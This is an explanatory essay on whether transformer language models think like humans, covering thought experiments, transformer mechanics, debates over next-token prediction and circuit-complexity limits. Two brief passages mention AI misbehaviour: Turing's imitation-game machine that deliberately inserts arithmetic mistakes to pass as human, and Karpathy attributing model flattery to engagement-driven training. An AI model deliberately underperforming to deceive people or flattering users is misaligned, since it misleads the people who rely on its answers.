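# Transformers and human cognition: whether they work alike, and whether capability requires it

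## Three ways a machine can match a human mind

A transformer is a type of artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. It processes a sequence, such as a text, by relating its items to one another. Researchers at Google Brain introduced the design in 2017 for machine translation, and it now underlies the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of mostly human text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews evidence that these models solve tasks that researchers had thought required human-like cognition, from school mathematics problems to tests of keeping track of another person's beliefs. In 2025 language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students.

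Researchers still disagree about whether such results mean that the models think as people do, partly because the phrase covers several claims. One is that transformers reach their answers by the same steps as people. Another is that training on human writing pushes them towards human ways of reasoning. A separate question is whether a machine needs human-like cognition to be generally capable. Answering any of these questions requires first specifying which features of the machine are supposed to match which features of the human mind.

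### One sum, three kinds of match

A calculator given 47 × 6 shows 282, which is correct. A child who has learned the written method might multiply 7 by 6 to get 42, write down the 2, forget to carry the 4, then multiply 4 by 6 to get 24 and answer 242. Someone who had watched a few hundred children do this sum could build a lookup table, a stored list of questions and answers, that returns 242 exactly as often as the children did.

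*Task success* means getting the right result by any method. *Behavioural match* means giving the answers people give, including their mistakes, and doing worse on the problems people find harder. *Process match* means reaching answers through the same kinds of representations and steps that people use.

The calculator has task success but no behavioural match with the children, since it never returns 242. Whether it has process match depends on what happens inside it, which the display does not show. A computer can work in binary, where doubling a number only requires shifting its digits. As 6 is 4 + 2, the machine can shift 47 once to get 94 and again to get 188, then add the two. Schools do not teach that method, but a calculator that kept its numbers in decimal, multiplied digit by digit and carried would be doing something quite close to what the child was taught.

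The child who wrote 242 fails the task, but she matches other children who drop the carry in both behaviour and process, because she followed the same method and missed the same step. The lookup table matches the children's behaviour on this sum because it gives each answer as often as they do, so it also succeeds at the task only as often as they do. It doesn't match their process, because it has no multiplication or carrying step.

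New sums can help an observer who sees only the answers tell the table from a child. A child who forgets the carry in 38 × 7 writes 216 instead of 266. A program that runs the school method but sometimes skips the carrying step will sometimes produce 216 too, even though nobody entered that number, whereas the table has no entry for the sum. But the table's maker could add entries for 38 × 7 and every other two-digit sum, and could even attach a delay to each entry so that harder sums take longer. Behaviour is better evidence of process when the tests are varied and hard to foresee, but it is still indirect.

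### The imitation game and the giant table

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing saw that the game might be unfair to machines, because one could think in a way "very different from what a man does" and fail because the difference showed. He called this objection very strong but set it aside because it would not matter if a machine did play the game well. In the terms used here, the game tests for behavioural match.

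An interrogator could unmask a computer by its accuracy at arithmetic, and Turing's answer was that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately introduce mistakes. In a sample exchange early in the paper, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after a pause of about 30 seconds, gets the reply 105621. The correct sum is 105721; dropping the carry into the hundreds column gives the wrong one. A machine could produce this human mistake by working out the right sum and then altering it, which no child does. Here the machine has to give up task success to achieve a behavioural match.

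*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, by the philosopher Ned Block (1981), uses an extreme lookup table to argue against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Suppose that a large team of programmers lists every conversation that two parties could type within an hour, and keeps those in which one party's contributions all make sense. The list is enormous but finite, and a simple machine stores it. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine randomly picks a conversation that begins with A and types its next sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B, C and types the next sentence, and so on until the hour is up. The machine will respond sensibly to whatever anybody types, but Block judges that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every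 clever reply.

Block estimated the size of the table using figures he admitted were partly arbitrary. He assumed 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 such sentences in an hour, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argued that this didn't matter because the machine only needed to be logically possible, since his opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence. But no known kind of physical device could hold such a table. An actual language model that copes with conversations nobody has had before must therefore be doing something other than retrieving them whole, although it may still be retrieving pieces of them.

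*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes what the example is meant to prove. It argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of the nature of its processes. This is a disagreement about the concept of intelligence. Whichever side is right, very different processes can produce the same answer, and showing this doesn't require a giant table.

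Block also wanted to prevent the opposite mistake. He imagined Martians who behave just as humans do. They trade with people, write for their journals and enjoy their films, but psychologists then discover that Martian minds run on quite different mechanisms. Block thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. His position rules out certain kinds of process, including the table's, as a source of intelligence, but does not require the human kind. On his view, finding that transformers lack process match would not settle whether they are intelligent.

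### What counts as the same process

A brain and a computer chip have no parts in common, so in one sense they never do anything the same way. To compare their processes, we have to choose a level of detail. Marr (1982), writing about vision, distinguished three levels and explained them using the example of a supermarket cash register.

The top level concerns what the device computes and why. The cash register adds, and addition is the right operation because it matches what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately, and returning an item cancels its price. Together these conditions define addition. The middle level concerns the representation and the algorithm, such as Arabic numerals and the rule of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom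 level concerns the physical machinery. An earlier working paper by Marr, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), had four levels; the extra one covered the point where an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms.

Because the levels are only loosely connected, the same algorithm can run on very different machinery. Marr observed that a child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as the wires and transistors of a cash register. Process match is a claim about this middle level, the level of the algorithm. The levels are not wholly independent, however. Marr pointed out that some styles of algorithm suit one kind of machinery better than another, and that brains and computers are wired differently. A brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while the computers of his day had roughly as many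 connections as switching elements.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a similar line for computer models of the mind. He called a match of inputs and outputs *weak equivalence* and a match at the level of the program, whatever hardware runs it, *strong equivalence*, according to a message in a University of Southampton discussion archive, *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*. These correspond roughly to behavioural match and process match. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, class notes from 1998, Pylyshyn used arithmetic to explain why weak equivalence is not enough for psychology. Computers routinely do sums by operations unlike the ones children learn in school, so a program can get sums right without explaining how people do them.

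The same notes describe a thought experiment about a sealed box that emits electrical pulses. Double pulses normally come before single ones, and the order reverses only after a longer pattern of long, short, long, short. A model that reproduces this regularity would be easy to build but would reveal almost nothing about the box, because the box is transmitting English in Morse code. A double pulse is the letter i, a single pulse is e, the longer pattern is c, and the regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box were fed German instead, the pattern would disappear with no change to the wiring. Pylyshyn concluded that a regularity in behaviour may come from what a system represents rather than how it is built. Likewise, a language model's output could have a human pattern because the text it was trained on had it.

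Experimenters who want to compare more than inputs and outputs have usually measured processing times and the relative difficulty of problems, and asked people how they solved them. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that no such evidence can decide between rival computational models unless the states in the models correspond, type by type, to states of the brain. It concludes that research on mental procedures must go together with research on the brain. This is a strict standard, and many psychologists work without it. With transformers, the model's side of the comparison can be inspected, because anyone who has the weights can record every number the model computes.

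### How a transformer turns text into text

Before 2017, most language networks were recurrent. They read a text one word at a time and updated a fixed-size internal memory, the hidden state, at each step. Long texts were a problem because early details had to be squeezed into that memory or overwritten. The transformer dropped the hidden state and gave each position in the text direct access to other positions. This also made training much faster, because the hardware could process all positions of a training text at once.

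**Tokens and vectors.** The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann report that a common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. Each identifier selects a vector, a list of numbers the model has learned for that token, and the model adds information about the token's position. At this stage, the vector for "bat" may carry features related to both sport and animals.

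**Attention.** From each token's vector the model computes three further vectors, named the query, the key and the value. Millière (2025), in *Transformers*, describes the use of these in two steps: the query of the current token is compared with the keys of the others to give scores of relevance, and the model then mixes the values in proportion to those scores. In symbols, the weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

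weight(*i*, *j*) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

and the result for token *i* is Σⱼ weight(*i*, *j*) vⱼ. Here qᵢ · kⱼ is the dot product of query and key (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results), and d is the length of a key. In a model that generates text, *j* and *m* run over token *i* itself and the tokens before it, never over later ones. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. This operation is called softmax.

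Suppose the scaled scores for "bat" are 2 for "baseball", 1 for "swung" and 0 for "the". These figures are invented, and a real calculation would include every token up to this point. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. About two thirds of the information "bat" receives therefore comes from "baseball", and its animal-related features may fade. Each layer has many attention heads that do this in parallel with different learned queries and keys, so one may come to track grammar and another meaning.

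**Layers.** After attention, a small network called the feed-forward part transforms each token's vector separately. Attention and the feed-forward part together make one layer. A model stacks many layers, each working on the output of the one below. Engineers fix the number of layers when they design the model. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

**Probabilities and sampling.** After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After "47 × 6 =" a model might give "282" a probability of 0.95 and "242" a probability of 0.01 (again invented, and assuming each number is a single token). The program then draws one token, usually at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts a new forward pass. A setting called temperature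 controls how often the program draws less probable tokens.

From the outside, this looks like the lookup table, which also returned several answers in set proportions. But the model computes the proportions from the preceding text, and it will do so for 38 × 7 even if that problem never appeared in its training data.

### Training, and what nobody wrote down

A new transformer has random weights and produces gibberish. *Pretraining* adjusts those weights to make the model better at predicting text. The model receives text from an enormous collection, much of it from the internet, and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for p = 0.5 and about 0.11 for p = 0.9. The program adjusts every weight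 slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this across the collection. The text is the only standard of correctness, so if a page reads "47 × 6 = 242", the update raises the probability of 242, even though the correct answer is 282.

The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant or problem solver. Developers may train the model on examples of instructions followed by good responses, or have human raters judge its outputs and then train it to produce more of the kind they prefer. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes, such as a correct final answer, instead of supplying text to copy.

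So-called reasoning models are post-trained to write intermediate text, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. For the sum above, it might be 40 × 6 = 240, then 7 × 6 = 42, then 240 + 42 = 282. Each line becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so the model can use the 240 without working it out again. The text serves as working memory, much as paper does for the child. It looks like human working, and Keller and Eisenmann say developers intend it to model verbalised thought, but this doesn't establish how faithfully it records the computation in the layers.

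Engineers wrote the program that runs a transformer, but Keller and Eisenmann use Marr's levels to show that this does not tell us how the transformer does arithmetic. The hardware is well understood, the software specifies a definite series of matrix multiplications, and the training objective is known. Even so, researchers have been unable to predict many of the models' abilities from the objective, data and architecture. The matrix multiplications are the same whether the model is adding or writing a sonnet. Nobody wrote the procedure by which the trained weights produce 282, and a process match would require that procedure to resemble the child's.

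### Transformer and brain side by side

The visual cortex of mammals inspired convolutional networks, an older neural network design for images. The transformer did not come directly from cognitive science. Millière warns that the name "attention" can mislead here, because it refers to the weighted mixing described above, not to a theory of human attention. The table compares a standard transformer language model with a human brain.

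| | Transformer language model | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Depth and recurrence | A fixed number of layers per forward pass, with no loops inside the pass; output returns as input only through the text already written | Dense feedback connections; activity can circulate for as long as a problem takes |
| Memory | Long-term information in the weights; direct access to every token of the current text, up to a length limit | Working memory for a few items; long-term memory that fades and changes with recall |
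| Learning after training | Weights normally stay fixed during use; new information in the text affects the output only while it remains there | Connections between nerve cells keep changing throughout life |
| Body and senses | No body; text input, and in many recent models images and sound converted into tokens | A living body, with sight, hearing, touch, movement and needs such as hunger |
| Source of experience | A very large stock of writing, mostly by other people, followed by examples, ratings and rewards | Perception, action and conversation from infancy, with reading added later |

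Several of the entries describe the model alone, and products built on it can reduce those differences. A developer can store notes from one conversation and insert them into the next, or retrain a model on newer data. Chain of thought creates a kind of loop, because the model uses the text it has written as input for its next steps. This helps because the fixed stack of layers limits what the model can compute in a single pass. Engineers have also adapted transformers for robotics, which gives the network a body of sorts.

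The last row doesn't show that the difference is one of scale as well as kind. Language models train on billions of words or more, while a child encounters millions, and they learn at correspondingly different speeds. Some researchers have begun to train small models under conditions closer to a child's. They use a few million words and, as Millière describes, replace curated web text with transcripts of parents talking with their children.

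## Arguments about what predicting human text requires

People wrote most of the text that a language model learns to predict in pretraining. This can seem to imply that a network that predicts human writing well must think roughly as the writers did, and that it can't become cleverer than they were. Researchers and bloggers have argued over both claims since 2023. They rely mostly on thought experiments, which are good for showing that a conclusion doesn't follow but are much weaker evidence of what trained networks do.

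### The product before its factors

Most of the other arguments are replies to or extensions of one by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. (GPT is the name of OpenAI's series of language models.) He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of every text on the internet. He then asks whether that job could require more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of the text had.

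Yudkowsky thinks predicting text can be harder than writing it. One of his examples is a list, which probably exists somewhere online, where each line gives the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves. Suppose a line reads 8633, 89, 97. The writer chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A predictor sees 8633 first and has to factor it to know that 89 comes next. Dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, gives a whole number only on the 24th attempt. If the primes came first, the predictor would only have to multiply them.

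This difference affects the loss. A network that could predict only that a two-digit prime was coming could spread its probability evenly over the 21 of them, for a loss of ln 21, about 3.04 (treating each number as one token). A network that factored could bring the loss close to zero. Training therefore favours factoring if the network can do it and such lists are common enough to matter. With primes of several hundred digits, the writer still needs only one multiplication, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it on an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't manage it for large primes, but his argument requires only that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.

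More ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports findings that the researchers may not have foreseen. Someone may spend an hour writing a rap battle, but the network gets only one pass through its layers to predict each token. A person inventing a nonsense word can choose anything, but a predictor would need an extremely accurate model of that person to give the right word a probability of 20%.

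Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting particular texts, which is more than producing text that looks human.
2. Predicting a particular text can require abilities that its writer did not use, or did not have.
3. The training task is therefore different from being a human, and harder.
4. It would be surprising if a network that solved such a task ended up thinking the way humans do.

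The first step describes the loss function, and the factoring case is enough to establish the second. Together they show that human text does not set a ceiling on what prediction can reward. A commenter under the essay still doubted that this mattered in practice. He argued that a network trained only on human chess games would learn to play human chess, and that Stockfish, a program built to win, would easily beat it. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, pointed out that texts often state an outcome before the events that led to it. If game records named the winner before the moves, as the factoring case gives the answer before the work, a good enough predictor given the words "white wins" might continue with better moves than any player in its data.

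### Harder than what?

Yudkowsky calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, disputed this in a reply to Yudkowsky's essay the next day. He wrote that part of what a human brain does is minimise error in predicting the signals from its senses, and that this task has no upper limit either. For example, a friend of his had analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider, and to anticipate those readings, a brain needs a model of what enormous numbers of particle collisions produce. Doing either task perfectly would require understanding everything there is to understand. For people and networks as they are, which task is harder depends on how well we require each to perform.

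Yudkowsky agreed that the comparison between perfect performances would be false and said he hadn't meant to make it. He had been answering people who think that a system trained to imitate human text can't acquire abilities humans lack. Kulveit didn't dispute that answer, but he rejected inferring the nature of a system from the difficulty of the task it attempts. He observed that people try to predict lottery numbers, and that imagining a mind that would succeed teaches us almost nothing about human minds.

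The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the same point with a game. Suppose you play rock, paper, scissors and see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player can ignore the encrypted message and win a third of the time without doing anything difficult. Language models are far from perfect prediction, so we can infer little about them from what perfect prediction would require.

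The one direct comparison of people and models on this task is *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), which reports two experiments on ordinary web text. People guessed the next token correctly less often than GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which were small models even then. People also had worse perplexity, which measures how much probability a predictor gives to the tokens that actually follow. A participant in a later discussion objected that such tests handicap people artificially. If the result is accepted, it counts against the idea that better prediction means greater ability, because GPT-2-large wrote far less coherently than the people it outpredicted.

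Another comment under Yudkowsky's essay suggests that a model can predict text better than people do by being slightly better at thousands of unremarkable words, without any feat that resembles factoring. Given "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", a human reader cares whether the model knows the country, but "rainy" and "capital" count just as heavily in the loss.

### From a harder task to an unfamiliar mind

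Even if the task is harder, the solution need not be unlike human thought. A network could factor 8633 by dividing by successive primes. It could also find that 8633 is 16 less than 93², which makes it 93² − 4², or (93 − 4) × (93 + 4), a method Fermat used in the seventeenth century. Or it could store all 231 products of two-digit primes and look the answer up. All three methods give the same probability to 89 and so the same loss. People invented the first two. None of the three repeats what the writer did, which was to multiply, but a method can differ from what the writer did on this occasion and still resemble human thinking.

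A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* noticed that an argument that networks think differently from humans should depend on whether their task is different, not on how difficult it is. This version of the argument is fairer, but a different task gives only a reason to suspect a different method. To estimate how likely a different method is, we would need to know which methods fit into a network of a given size and which of them training tends to find. Yudkowsky's essay does not address either question.

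Kulveit thought that a network's limited resources could push it either toward or away from the human process. A network has a fixed number of layers and weights, and few of them will go to predicting nonsense words it has almost no chance of guessing. He divided human errors into random ones, which nobody can predict with a reasonable amount of computation, and systematic ones, where the simplest way to predict the mistake is often to run the process that produced it. For example, to predict a page of homework by the child who drops her carries, a network could hardly do better than to multiply by the school method and leave out the carrying step. Pressure to save resources would then produce a process match, but it would work against a match where a network could predict the same words with less computation than the human process requires.

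Christiano expected models to think in ways very unlike humans, but asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say, or *by* predicting what a person would say. One way to test this is to ask a model for the outcome of a news story, and then ask it to predict a person reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second request gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from reproducing steps that people take, and those steps work for the model for the same reason they work for people. Christiano thought a model could guess well directly because it has absorbed more news than any person, but copying human steps seemed to him the most useful way to apply models to most economically valuable work.

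### Aliens, log files and shared mistakes

*LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a May 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, states the general principle behind Yudkowsky's argument, that a system can predict a process well without having a similar internal structure. The post covers only the prediction of one or a few tokens at a time, not chain of thought.

The post's main thought experiment concerns whether a transformer that aliens trained on the text of their own internet would think like the aliens or work much as our transformers do. The question separates two influences that always occur together in real models, the design of the network and the human origin of the text. If design matters more, the two transformers will resemble each other more than either resembles the writers of its text. The post leaves the answer open, and says that human brains, alien brains and both transformers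 might all be similar in some important way. It also asks whether a network trained on both human and alien text could translate between them without having seen any translations. If it could, it would be learning very differently from the linguist Daniel Everett, who, in a demonstration the post mentions, works out an unfamiliar language by talking with one of its speakers.

The author also imagines a network trained only on the logs of computer programs. One way to predict the next line of a log is to guess what the program does and run it mentally. Another is to remember many logs and interpolate between them, which is closer to what the author expects a transformer to do. The author adds that even a person who runs a Python program in their head doesn't translate it into machine code as a computer would. This is only a difference of hardware, because someone who follows the program line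 by line, updating each variable in the right order, still has a process match with the computer.

The post's most contentious claims are about errors. It admits that the models of the time often made mistakes like those of a distracted person, and gives two explanations that don't require similar thinking. The first is that the model and the person may be about equally good at the task, and there are many ways to be wrong. The second is that the task may have no right answer. For example, the author gave an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, the transcript of a Python session that contradicted itself, and asked what token should come next. A person and a model might both be split between the same options because the transcript offers no others.

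The first explanation, equal skill, would explain why a model and a child miss 47 × 6 about equally often, but not why both write 242. If there are many ways to be wrong, two unrelated methods should usually be wrong in different ways. A shared wrong answer needs a cause, which could be the same missed step or pages in the training data that give 242 as the answer. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay*, an essay on the blog Experience Machines, makes a related point against people who excuse models by saying that everyone errs. It argues that the informative questions are which errors a system makes and in what pattern.

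Two commenters disagreed with the conclusion of *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*. One linked more than a dozen papers, most of them comparing language models with recordings of human brain activity, and said that together they were evidence against the view that the models are very alien. Another reader had looked at one or two such papers and found them weak. The post's author replied that the papers concern the parts of the brain that process language, while the post was about human thinking as a whole. By the end, the author and the commenter who had linked the papers nearly agreed, with the commenter settling for "somewhat alien, not highly alien".

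The person whose earlier remarks had inspired the Python example raised the other objection. He argued that asking someone to write down a probability for every possible next token makes them stop and build an explicit model of the situation, so the fair comparison for one forward pass is a large group of experienced programmers, each making a snap judgement. He thought a transformer does the same sort of thing as human intuition, often far better, and compared GPT-4's chess to that of a blindfolded, slightly drunk grandmaster playing at high speed. He said a model would prove him wrong if it could natively debug an unfamiliar system by building a detailed picture of how it worked. Current models do debug unfamiliar software, but usually by writing out their reasoning and running the code, so this doesn't show what a single pass can do.

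### The actress and the drunks

In his 2023 essay Yudkowsky compared a predictor to an actress who works out which mistakes you will make and then performs them, without being as error-prone as you are. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page of the online supplement to his and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), develops the comparison. In its example, an excellent actress learns to predict each individual drunk in a particular bar. Nobody would expect this to make her drunk. Even if someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, she still wouldn't become drunk, because drunkenness would make her sloppy. She might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol, and since that would make her predictions worse, further adjustments would undo the change. Likewise, a network that predicts many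 accounts of psychedelic trips should not start to work as if it were on drugs.

The actress, however, already had a sober mind with its own habits, and learning the drunks' behaviour added to it. A new transformer has random weights, so it has no earlier character to keep. Intuitions about actresses, or about the birdwatcher in the same supplement who imitates birds without becoming one, therefore don't apply to it.

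The argument about adjusting her brain carries over better, since it doesn't depend on what was there before. Training will remove any feature that makes predictions worse overall. But this rules out only human features that interfere with predicting other people, and drunkenness is an example unusually favourable to the argument. Sorting animals into the kinds people recognise, or inferring what a speaker wants from what they have just said, would help a predictor, so the argument gives no reason to expect training to remove these abilities.

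Yudkowsky and Soares note that people can predict an angry friend by becoming a little angry themselves, because all human brains share a basic structure and each can serve as a template for another. A network doesn't start with such a brain, so they think its best method won't involve becoming angry first. They add that good reasoning about an uncertain event usually considers several possibilities at once instead of acting out one in detail.

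The same facts could support the opposite conclusion. Because human minds have so much in common, a network that must predict millions of writers can save effort by learning the common part once and adjusting it for each writer. That common part would then be a template the network had built for itself. The supplement could reply that this template would be a tool inside the predictor, as the role is for the actress. But that reply assumes that the network contains something separate from the roles it plays, which would need to be shown. On rival accounts, such as the persona selection model, the character that post-training picks out explains most of an assistant's behaviour. *If Anyone Builds It* holds that anyone who thinks training for humanlike behaviour makes the inner actress resemble her role owes a further argument, and neither side can make its case by thought experiment alone.

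### Prediction as a job, and the ghosts

Critics of language models also appeal to next-token prediction, usually to argue that the models cannot really think. Scott Alexander replies to them in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He distinguishes the process that shapes a system from what the system then does. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, but someone doing algebra isn't thinking about reproduction. Within a lifetime, according to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input and changing its connections when the prediction is wrong. People who learned addition partly by anticipating the teacher's next word don't feel that they are predicting anything when they add. Alexander argues that next-token prediction similarly shaped language models and may have given them an understanding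 of the world.

For evidence from inside a model, Alexander cites a study by researchers at Anthropic of how its model Claude decides where to break a line of text. Claude has to track how many characters the line already contains. It represents this count as a position along a curve that winds through about six dimensions, and it compares quantities by rotating such curves. A separate feature for each possible count would need about a hundred dimensions for a hundred-character line, and a single number would be too imprecise. The description "next-token predictor" gives no hint of these curves. Alexander notes that brains have strange geometry too. Neuroscientists have described cells that track an animal's location with activity in the shape of a high-dimensional torus, the surface of a ring.

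This argument works against the claim that prediction excludes thought. It does less to show that models think as we do, which Alexander doesn't quite assert. He calls the parallel between the two kinds of prediction very close but not exact, and expects some algorithmic differences. Two systems with similar training objectives may use different methods if the objective doesn't determine the method. The parallel also depends on predictive coding, an influential theory of the brain that isn't established fact. In the workshop paper *Bridging Predictive Minds*, Kulveit draws a similar comparison using active inference, a theory on which creatures reduce prediction error both by revising their expectations and by acting on the world. He concludes that language models fit the theory except that they lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results.

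Andrej Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, makes the same kind of comparison in *Animals vs Ghosts* but stresses the differences. He notes that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It can't have learned that from scratch, he argues, so evolution must have supplied most of the ability through DNA. AI companies can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on the internet. He calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" because it gives billions of weights a useful starting point. He describes the result as more like a ghost than an animal, an imperfect replica distilled statistically from humanity's documents. Further training might make the ghosts more like animals, he thinks, or they might stay permanently different, as planes are from birds, and still be enormously useful.

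In *The space of minds*, from November of the same year, Karpathy compares the pressures that shape animals with those that shape language models. Animals have to keep their bodies alive, and natural selection gave them fear, anger and a drive for status. They use much of their brainpower to deal with one another. Language models are shaped mostly by imitating text, then by rewards for solving set problems, and then by commercial tests of what keeps users coming back, which he blames for their tendency to flatter. An animal that fails badly at any one task may die, so selection requires all-round competence. Failure doesn't kill a model, so Karpathy expects its abilities to be more uneven.

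Karpathy and Alexander place pretraining at different points in the analogy. Alexander compares the AI company to evolution and pretraining to what a brain learns in its lifetime, which makes models and people look alike. Karpathy compares pretraining to evolution, so the differences between the two processes matter more. Both mappings are partly right. But Karpathy's list of differences mainly concerns motives and which tasks a system will be good at. It is weaker evidence about method, since different pressures sometimes lead to the same solution. In his own example, planes and birds differ in materials, power and control, but the wings of both keep them up by pushing air downwards.

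### Claims that an experiment could test

No experiment could establish which of those mappings is right. Nor could one establish whether predicting text is "harder" than being a human until someone specifies the standard of performance. Several of the other claims, however, imply predictions about trained networks.

Kulveit's claim about systematic errors is perhaps the easiest to test. Researchers could train a small transformer on homework from simulated pupils, some of whom always drop the carry, and leave 38 × 7 out of the training data. They could then check whether the network answers 216 after a page of such a pupil's work. If it does, ablation, which means switching off parts of the network, could help show how. The network might run the school method with a step missing, or it might work out 266 and then subtract 50, as the actress would. The argument about the drunks also implies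 that a network that has just continued a drunk's rambling should be as good as ever at predicting the sober barman who speaks next.

Researchers cannot obtain an alien internet, but they can train identical networks on human writing and on data that no person wrote, such as sensor readings, and compare the features that form in each. Features that appear in both cannot be due to human text. Christiano's question is also empirical, as he said himself, at least until models predict so well that following human steps no longer helps them.

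The commenter who compared transformers to human intuition proposed training people and a transformer from scratch on a new, partly predictable sequence to see whether they make the same errors. Because the sequence would be new to both, the transformer couldn't have copied human mistakes from its training text. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia, 2024) reports a less controlled comparison. It used passages for which many English speakers had each supplied a next word, and tested whether GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT spread their probability over the alternatives as the speakers had. The models matched the human spread rather poorly, which counts against a close behavioural match in those early models. However, they had learned from finished writing, and what people write after a phrase may differ from what they guess when asked to continue it.

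In the discussion of *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, its author welcomed the proposed test but doubted that any comparison of errors could change his mind unless someone also examined the mechanisms behind them. The commenter was already learning how to examine these mechanisms. He suspected that the networks' weights were not inscrutable and that the networks' characteristic mistakes would be a good place to start.

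## Formal results on what transformers can compute

Some limits on a transformer come from its design, whatever text it learns from. The most important one comes from its fixed number of layers. A transformer with 32 layers completes 32 successive rounds of computation before it picks the next token. A longer input adds work to each round but doesn't add rounds, whereas older recurrent networks took another step for every extra word.

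Theorists have formalized this observation in theorems about which problems a transformer can solve. Most of these theorems concern task success, but one, about learning from human data, is meant to address whether transformers resemble people.

### Wide but shallow circuits

The theorems compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn 0s and 1s into other 0s and 1s. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A threshold gate can take any number of inputs and outputs 1 if at least a set number of them are 1. With a threshold of 3, for example, it outputs 1 when it receives 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.

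A circuit takes inputs of one fixed length, so solving a problem for inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length. TC⁰ is the class of problems that families of threshold circuits can solve when the depth is the same for every input length n and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For example, deciding whether more than half of a binary string's digits are 1s is in TC⁰, because a single threshold gate can do it.

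Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate a transformer. Attention adds up many values at once, and threshold circuits can compute such sums in constant depth. Since the number of layers is also constant, so is the total depth. A transformer can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰.

The proof assumes that, for an input of n tokens, each number inside the transformer has at most a fixed multiple of log n bits. This is enough to record the position of any token but too little to store a long text in one number. Earlier proofs that transformers could run any program had assumed infinite precision. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, which is stricter than the proof's limit once the input is long enough. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that transformers remain in the same class even with far more precision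 than is practical, so the result doesn't depend on the exact precision assumed.

Three other conditions matter more for interpreting the result. First, the bound applies as inputs grow without limit, so a particular model may still solve a hard problem on short inputs. Second, it covers only a single forward pass, not a model that reads back its own output. Third, proving that transformers cannot solve a problem also requires proving that the problem lies outside TC⁰. Nobody has done this for any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, so the negative results depend on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe.

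Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that the limit results from the parallel processing that makes training fast, and that other equally parallel designs will probably have similar limits. They also suggested, without evidence, that the limit might help by narrowing the range of procedures that training has to search.

### Five cups

Suppose five cups, labelled A to E, stand in positions 1 to 5. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 2. The order changes from ABCDE to CBADE, CBEDA, CDEBA and finally DCEBA. The task is to read a list of swaps and give the final order.

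A light switch is easier to follow than the cups because you only need to know whether the number of presses is odd, and a threshold circuit can count all the presses at once. With the cups, the order of the swaps matters. Swapping 1 and 3 and then 3 and 5 gives CBEDA, but reversing those two swaps gives EBADC. Order also matters with three cups, yet a constant-depth circuit can find their final arrangement by keeping two kinds of count, so order alone doesn't make the problem hard. Five is the smallest number of cups for which nobody knows of such a circuit.

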